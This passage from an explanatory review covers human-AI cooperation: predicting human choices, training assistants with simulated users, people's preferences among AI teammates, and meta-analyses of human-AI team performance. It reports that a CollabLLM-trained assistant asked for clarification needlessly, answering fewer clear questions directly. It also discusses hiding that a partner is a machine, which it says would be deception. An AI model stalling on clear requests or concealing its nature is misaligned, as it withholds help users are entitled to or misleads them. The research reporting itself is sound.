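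Post-training can also aim directly at human-likeness. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues made a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling on slot machines, memorising letters and sorting objects. The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained only new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the words that recorded a person's response counted towards the loss, so the model learned to predict people's choices and not the instructions.

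The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of training. Its average loss was 0.44, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 64%. The average loss was 0.58 (56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 (57%) for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur could also predict people's choices in some tasks that differed from its training data. When the researchers added a third option to a gambling task that had only two in the training data, Centaur gave people's choices an average probability of about 66%, compared with 38% for the specialised model. In logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover, Centaur still predicted answers better than Llama, but its loss of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only 19% for each actual answer.

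These figures come from predicting a person's next choice when the model can see all their earlier ones. A stand-in for a person has to produce a whole series of choices by itself. When Centaur did this in a gambling task, it earned an average reward of 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. Another test came from a study in which people predicted the moves of human or artificial players in economic games. Like those people, Centaur did better with human players, predicting 64% of their moves correctly, compared with 35% of the artificial players' moves.

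Critics doubt that this is a model of the human mind. For *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University took four of the tasks on which Centaur does best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose option J. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when it saw only the sequence of choices. The researchers conclude that Centaur relies on patterns in the answers, such as a person's tendency to repeat a choice, instead of understanding the task.

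Their own results weaken this conclusion, because Centaur did significantly worse in all these conditions than with the proper instructions. The instruction to choose J is also a strange test for a predictor. If the transcript shows a person choosing freely between options, the best prediction is that they will keep doing so, regardless of the instructions at the top.

Other objections matter more for cooperation. According to Science (2025), critics noted that Centaur can recall far too many digits and react faster than any human. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the basic limits of human thinking and that successful prediction explains nothing. The lack of explanation is mainly a problem for psychologists, because an agent can practise with a partner without an explanation of how that partner works. But an agent that practises with a partner that remembers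 more than people can may learn to rely on a memory that people do not have.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that Centaur always performs the same task, continuing a story about someone in an experiment. The paper accepts that Centaur may do this very well.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more optimistic. It used Centaur's simulated choices to look for theories that also hold for people, and it lists three conditions that probably made this work. The task was close to the training data, participants got no feedback on whether they were right, and each choice was independent of the last. The third condition matters because *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) had reported that Centaur differs from people in how one choice depends on earlier ones. Cooperation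 almost by definition doesn't meet this condition, since partners keep reacting to each other.

### Expecting people to be rational

A general assistant is not specially trained on human choices, so its predictions about people come from the text it was trained on and its post-training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested these predictions with 9,831 choices between gambles. For example, someone might choose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but many people take the certain 3. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models what a person would choose.

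When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would take the option with the higher average. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices, which correlated only 0.48 with the rule. In the noisily rational model, GPT-4o's predictions correspond to a β that is too high. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people do.

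Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but hardly more human-like. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, seemed to make some predictions without using the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the task by showing the models which set of objects a person had chosen and asking them to infer what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. A model can therefore interpret people's choices much as another person would and still be wrong about what they will do next. This may help an assistant seem understanding, since its users would make the same mistakes.

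None of the 2026 studies directly repeats this test, but several provide relevant evidence. Post-training widened the gap most in experiments on reasoning and language, which fits the idea that developers train human errors out of their models. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models' predictions for single-round games were closer to game-theoretic solutions than base models' predictions were.

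In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the text presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than as routine. People's choices shift in the same direction. Current models therefore don't choose by dispassionate calculation, and neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

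The models probably get there by a different route, however. A psychological theory of such choices values a product at

*a* × quality − *b* × price

and predicts that thinking of a purchase as a treat raises *a* relative to *b*. To check this, Sun and colleagues varied prices and qualities slightly for ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both expected changes, more attention to quality and less to price. The comparison is with a theory and earlier research, not with people who made the same choices. Sun and colleagues also asked what the models would buy, not what they expect people to buy. The claim that assistants overestimate human rationality therefore remains likely for current models, but its size is unknown.

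### Training an assistant with a simulated user

Like the agents in Overcooked, an assistant needs to practise with a stand-in for people. Post-training usually rewards each reply separately, so a chatbot learns to answer at once even when it would do better to ask what the user wants. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user to correct this.

Training proceeds in these steps:

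1. The researchers take a goal from an existing article, coding problem or maths problem. They give it to GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user, and hide it from the assistant.
2. The assistant writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
3. For each reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns.
4. The researchers score these continuations and average the scores. The average is the reward for the reply.
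5. They train the assistant to prefer replies with higher rewards.

The score for a conversation is

*R* = *S* − min(λ × length, 1) + *E*

*S* measures how well the final document, program or answer matches the goal. The middle term penalises long conversations by at most 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *E* is another language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

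Suppose λ is 0.0002 per token (a token is a word or part of a word). If the assistant guesses what the user wants and the user has to correct it, the conversation might end after 2,500 tokens with *S* = 0.4 and *E* = 0.4, for a reward of 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.3. If the assistant asks a question first, the conversation might end after 1,500 tokens with *S* = 0.7 and *E* = 0.8, for a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.2. A judge that scores only the next reply may rate the guess higher because it looks more complete. This happened in one of the researchers' examples, where the user wanted a program to split a text into words.

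Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the original model and with a version simply told to ask questions. With simulated users, the trained assistant's task results were on average 18.5% better than those of the better alternative. That percentage is relative to low starting scores. In maths, for instance, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The assistant also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

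A study with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk tested whether the training also worked with real users. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Users of the original model complained that it agreed with everything, while some users of the trained one had to repeat information.

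This is good evidence that training an assistant with a simulated user can help real users. It does not show that GPT-4o-mini imitated a user well, because Wu and colleagues did not train a second assistant with a more realistic simulated user for comparison.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups played airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks, served by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

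The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They gave their details early, stayed polite and rarely got angry when something went wrong. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 1% of the time. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overall resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers described the differences to one model and told it to behave more like a person, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

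Language models also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 gave it much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had interacted with it did. The automatic check of task success was a poor guide to users' opinions too, since users considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failed to be successful.

The people in this study were also playing a part, so real customers with a real missed flight may differ even more. The study is also about testing, and an unrealistic user might still be good enough for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same.

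One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model trained further on real people's messages to chatbots. This is behaviour cloning again, with messages instead of moves. In a study, 283 people saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one at each turn of a writing task.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
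|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against no such training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the cloned user, against no such training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the cloned user, against the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practice with the role-playing user brought no measurable benefit, although the assistant's reward had risen during training. The assistant had learned to do well with that particular user, much as self-play agents do well with their training partners but fail in cross-play. In simulation, it scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing user and 72.9 with the cloned one. The assistant trained with the cloned user scored 82.5 with that user and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which it had not trained with.

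On a benchmark of real users' requests, Suh and colleagues found that role-playing users made better training partners if they had varied personalities or started from real opening messages, but the cloned user was still better. Using a larger language model improved the cloned user but did not significantly improve the role-playing one. The cloned user's advantage was greatest in creative writing and absent in maths and programming, where success depends less on understanding the user.

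The failure of the role-playing user seems to contradict CollabLLM's success with real people, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, rewarded short conversations and scored each reply by what followed it. Suh and colleagues did not test CollabLLM's method with a cloned user, which would show whether it could have done even better.

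The customer-service study also provides some conflicting evidence. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation scored between 47 and 67 for realism, below most general-purpose models. They struggled to follow detailed instructions about which customer to play, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A cloned user may therefore suit open conversation better than tasks with a fixed script. As Jiang and colleagues found with models of drivers, measures of realism do not reliably predict which partner is best for training.

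Suh and colleagues' assistants had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and a win rate of 58% is a modest gain. Like every clone in this field, a cloned user may also encounter behavior unlike any in its training data. It learned from conversations with older chatbots, and as the assistant changes during training, the assistant's replies may become less and less like the ones those users answered.

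## How people judge and treat AI partners, and how well the teams perform

People sometimes prefer to work with an agent that earns fewer points. In a study by Jha and colleagues, for example, players rated Cross-Environment Cooperation as a better partner than E3T even though they scored lower with it. Researchers measure these preferences by asking people to rate a partner on a scale, choose between two partners, or decide whether to keep their current one.

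### Similar scores, different ratings

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play Hanabi with two agents. One agent, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules. The other learned through Other-Play, the training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

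The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and be more popular, because its training had prepared it for unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and considered it the better Hanabi player. They rated the two agents about equally only on mental workload. Some comments suggest that this was because a few people had given up on cooperating with the learned agent and so found it undemanding. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

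Even people who did well with the learned agent disliked it. Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 in one game with it. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the learned agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

The 19 experts rated the learned agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. Experience also correlated with higher scores with SmartBot (*r* = 0.25), while the correlation was weaker and not significant with the learned agent (*r* = 0.19). The two correlations are too close to be strong evidence for Siu and colleagues' explanation.

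With only 29 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in scores. It also tested only one agent of each kind, so it cannot show that people generally prefer rule-based agents to learned ones. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 241 people, suggests that they have no such general preference. Some learned agents were among the best rated, and agents that appeared to blunder got lower ratings. Scores again predicted ratings only weakly.

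Ratings have their own weaknesses. In the first Hanabi study, people's ratings of the team's play correlated only weakly with the score (*r* = 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with it. Question wording also varies between studies, which makes the results hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two standard questionnaires, developed with data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

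### Human-like, predictable or considerate

SmartBot's popularity does not show whether people want a human-like partner or a predictable one. Rule-based agents like SmartBot often draw on human knowledge of the game, so they may be both. But a partner can have one quality without the other. A cook who always fills the left-hand pot is predictable but not very human-like, while a human stranger may be hard to predict.

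*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate them. In its game, a person and an AI agent each steer a figure around a circular area and collect points by intercepting moving targets. They share the goal of a high team score, but the screen also shows what each has earned. The researchers wrote five versions of the agent:

- Ignorant collects as many points as it can and takes no account of the person.
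- Omit leaves alone any target the person is already chasing.
- Divide keeps to a different part of the area.
- Delay imitates human limits on making decisions.
- Bottom-Feeder goes for targets the person is unlikely to want.

People tried two of these agents and chose the one they preferred. They chose Ignorant in 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when targets were plentiful. They most often chose Bottom-Feeder (67%) and Omit (65%) when targets were scarce, and Divide (68%) and Omit (62%) when targets were plentiful. Delay, the agent with human-like limits, was not in the top two in either case.

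People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, though a gap bothered them less when they were ahead. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that took targets they themselves were already chasing. They seem to have wanted a partner that left them something useful to do. Neither the person's score nor the agent's score predicted which agent people chose, and predictability doesn't explain the choices either, because people said they understood the intentions of all five agents about equally well.

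This consideration lowered the team's score only slightly. When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant scored highest, with Omit close behind. When targets were plentiful, teams with Omit scored slightly higher than teams with Ignorant, though the difference was not significant. Seeing individual scores may have made people more sensitive to unequal contributions than they would be in Overcooked, which has only a team score.

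### Warmth and competence

When interests conflict, people also have to judge whether a partner means well. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* with a game called Coins. Two players of different colours walk around a room and pick up coins of either colour. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If each player picks up ten coins of their own colour, both earn 10 points. If five of each player's ten coins are the other player's colour, both end up with 10 − 5 × 2 = 0.

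The researchers trained selfish agents, which valued only their own points, and prosocial agents, which also valued the other player's. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves. People then rated each partner on warmth (how warm and well-intentioned it seemed) and competence (how competent and intelligent it seemed).

In the first two experiments, people said which of two partners they preferred. In the third, they played one round with an agent and then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. The last two experiments added 2 points to every payoff so nobody could lose points. The table shows how well two sets of information predicted people's preferences, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect prediction.

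| Experiment | People | Prediction from the person's score | Prediction from warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference, original payoffs | 101 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Stated preference, no losses | 99 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Choice to stay or play alone | 301 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Warmth accounts for most of this. The warmer a partner seemed, the more likely people were to stay with it (odds ratio 2.1). Perceived competence had no significant effect on the decision to stay (*p* = .88), and in the first two experiments people tended to prefer the partner that seemed less competent. They preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one, perhaps because it took fewer of their coins. That can't be the whole explanation, because perceived competence still mattered after accounting for people's scores.

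The third experiment is the most convincing because people's choices affected how much money they earned. But "warmth" in Coins mostly reflects how an agent treats the other player's coins. The study shows that people notice and avoid selfishness, but not that a friendly manner would make up for it, or that warmth would matter as much in a game where both players always want the same thing.

### Cooperating with a machine

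People may also treat a partner differently because it is a machine. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that cooperated with people about as well as people do with each other, but the players did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine.

The researchers first compared 25 existing programs in repeated two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best one, S++, cooperated reliably with copies of itself but reached mutual cooperation with people in less than 30% of rounds. People also often failed to cooperate with each other.

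They then gave S++ the ability to exchange simple messages, and called the result S#. The program contains a set of strategies, such as proposing a fair deal and punishing a partner who breaks it. It sets aside strategies that are unlikely to earn its current target, and favours those that fit the partner's latest proposal. It follows one strategy for several rounds, sending messages that describe it, then updates its target and chooses again.

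In the final study, 66 people played three games with S# and with one another. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#, though either player could ignore them. Many participants could not tell S# from a person.

*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* points out that, without messages, the program S# often failed to get people to cooperate. It cooperated much better with copies of itself. People's prejudice against machines cannot explain the failure if they don't know they are playing with one. They apparently needed messages telling them what the program was proposing.

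*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested how knowing that a partner is a program affects cooperation. People played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a program, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and misled others. The program was better than people at getting players to cooperate when players believed it was human, but it lost that advantage when they knew it was a program.

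In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that participants cooperated less with an AI partner than with a person and took advantage of it more, even though they expected it to be just as cooperative. This suggests that distrust isn't the only possible reason people cooperate less with AI. McKee and colleagues note that the exploitation finding conflicts with some of their own evidence, because people who exploited the prosocial agents in Coins often felt guilty. One participant wrote that an agent had been "too nice" and that they tried not to take many of its points. These are selected comments, so they don't show how common such guilt is.

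An agent that plays exactly as a considerate person would may therefore still get less cooperation in return, because people feel less obliged to a machine. Hiding that the agent is a machine might restore their cooperation, but it would mean deceiving them. The people who played with GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' experiment did not know what their partner was, and might have coordinated with it less well if they had known.

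The problem is smaller in a common-payoff game, where nobody gains by exploiting a partner. It matters more on the road, for example, where a driver could cut in front of a car known to be automated and programmed to brake.

### The case against a partner like oneself

Another objection is that an AI partner resembling a person will share that person's weaknesses, and so add less to the team. Researchers call the benefit of combining different strengths complementarity, but they measure it differently. Some test whether the team does better than the person alone, some whether it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and others whether it does better than both a pair of people and a pair of AI agents.

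Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the price of a house. Their estimates are equally accurate and are not too high or too low on average, and the errors of each have a variance of σ². If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two estimates has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

When two estimates have uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0), averaging them halves the variance. At ρ = 0.8, averaging removes only 10% of the variance, and at ρ = 1 the second estimate adds nothing. A faithful imitation of the person would make errors that are highly correlated with the person's.

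A similar partner can even do harm if the person mistakes its agreement for independent evidence. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time when choosing between two diagnoses. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the AI only repeats what the doctor already knows, the chance is still 80%, but the doctor may feel 94% sure. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a WebWire press release from November 2026, describes an MIT study that found such misunderstandings can make human-AI teams less accurate.

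*Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that a formula combining human and machine judgements, weighted by confidence, can outperform either alone, even where the AI is already better than people. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar advantage for mixed groups of people and AI systems.

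The objection is stronger against agents that act like people, such as clones and agents with a strong anchor policy, than against agents that only use a model of people to choose a good response. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a Hanabi agent that trained with a clone of one player and developed a style that complemented the player's instead of copying it. Bottom-Feeder, which collected what people left behind, also differed from its partner and was popular.

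Partners can also be alike in one respect and different in another. For example, a Hanabi agent could follow human conventions for reading hints but never forget a hint. A designer would want an agent's conventions to match people's and its errors to differ, but an agent cloned from human play copies both.

### Teams compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of how much human-AI teams gain from working together. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

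The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average of the team − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

If results typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points less than the comparison.

| Experiments | Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| All | Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
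| Choosing between options | Better of the two alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | Better of the two alone | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people | Better of the two alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | Better of the two alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, AI therefore helped people, but the teams did worse than the stronger partner would have done alone. The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger, as two tasks from a single study by other researchers illustrate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

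Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it sometimes reject good advice and make the team perform worse. This only partly fits the complementarity objection. In the bird task, people gained from an AI that was weaker than they were, so it must have been right in some cases where they were wrong. But in the hotel task, people had a stronger partner and didn't make full use of it, so different strengths are useful only if somebody can tell whose judgement to follow.

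Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this verdict is too pessimistic. The team, led by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 studies told participants the correct answer after each case.

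The researchers then compared results from studies with and without such feedback. As in the meta-analysis, a positive *g* means that the team did better than the better of its two members working alone.

| Conditions | Number of results | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
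| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback seems to help most when the AI also explains its advice. An explanation can make bad advice sound convincing, but people who find out the right answers can learn which explanations to trust. Feedback had an estimated benefit of 0.60 (95% interval 0 to 0.94) in studies with explanations and no clear benefit in studies without them.

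The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that −0.23 is a fixed limit on what teams can do, but it does not establish that teams with feedback beat the better partner, because both intervals for feedback include zero. The most encouraging estimate comes from only 24 results. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers accounted for the factors in the original meta-analysis, one at a time. Averages over a whole session may also hide improvement towards the end, so the benefit of learning could be larger than these figures suggest.

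Working with AI does not always help people learn. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help improved results in tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension while people had it. But people who lost access after about ten minutes of use did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had help. People can become better at using an AI while becoming worse at the task itself, and someone who loses skill at the task may also lose the ability to notice the AI's mistakes.

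Chatbots could give people explanations and feedback suited to their needs. Stefan Herzog, who worked on the reanalysis, warns that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and so do not count as independent feedback (Max Planck Neuroscience, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, 2026). People still need another way to find out what is correct.

### From advice to joint action

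These figures may not apply to joint action. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The main difficulty was knowing when to accept the AI's advice. In Overcooked, both cooks act at once and neither can veto the other's move, so they can fail by blocking each other even if each judges the situation correctly.

The meta-analysis also required results for a person alone and for the AI alone, which excludes tasks that neither can do alone, such as cooking in the Forced Coordination kitchen. Studies of joint action often compare human-AI teams with pairs of people or pairs of AI agents instead. Roessling and colleagues' human-AI teams performed worse than both kinds of pair, whether the agent played at full speed or at human speed.

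Only three experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is closer to how two cooks divide their work. Their average *g* was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true average could be a large gain or a moderate loss.

The point about learning probably carries over better. Games give quick feedback, because players see at once when a card does not fit or a soup goes undelivered. In Siu and colleagues' first study, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second (*p* = .009), even though people changed partners in between. Zhang and colleagues had people play only one game with each agent, which is a fair test of how an agent works with a stranger but gives little evidence of how well the same two partners would play after a week together.
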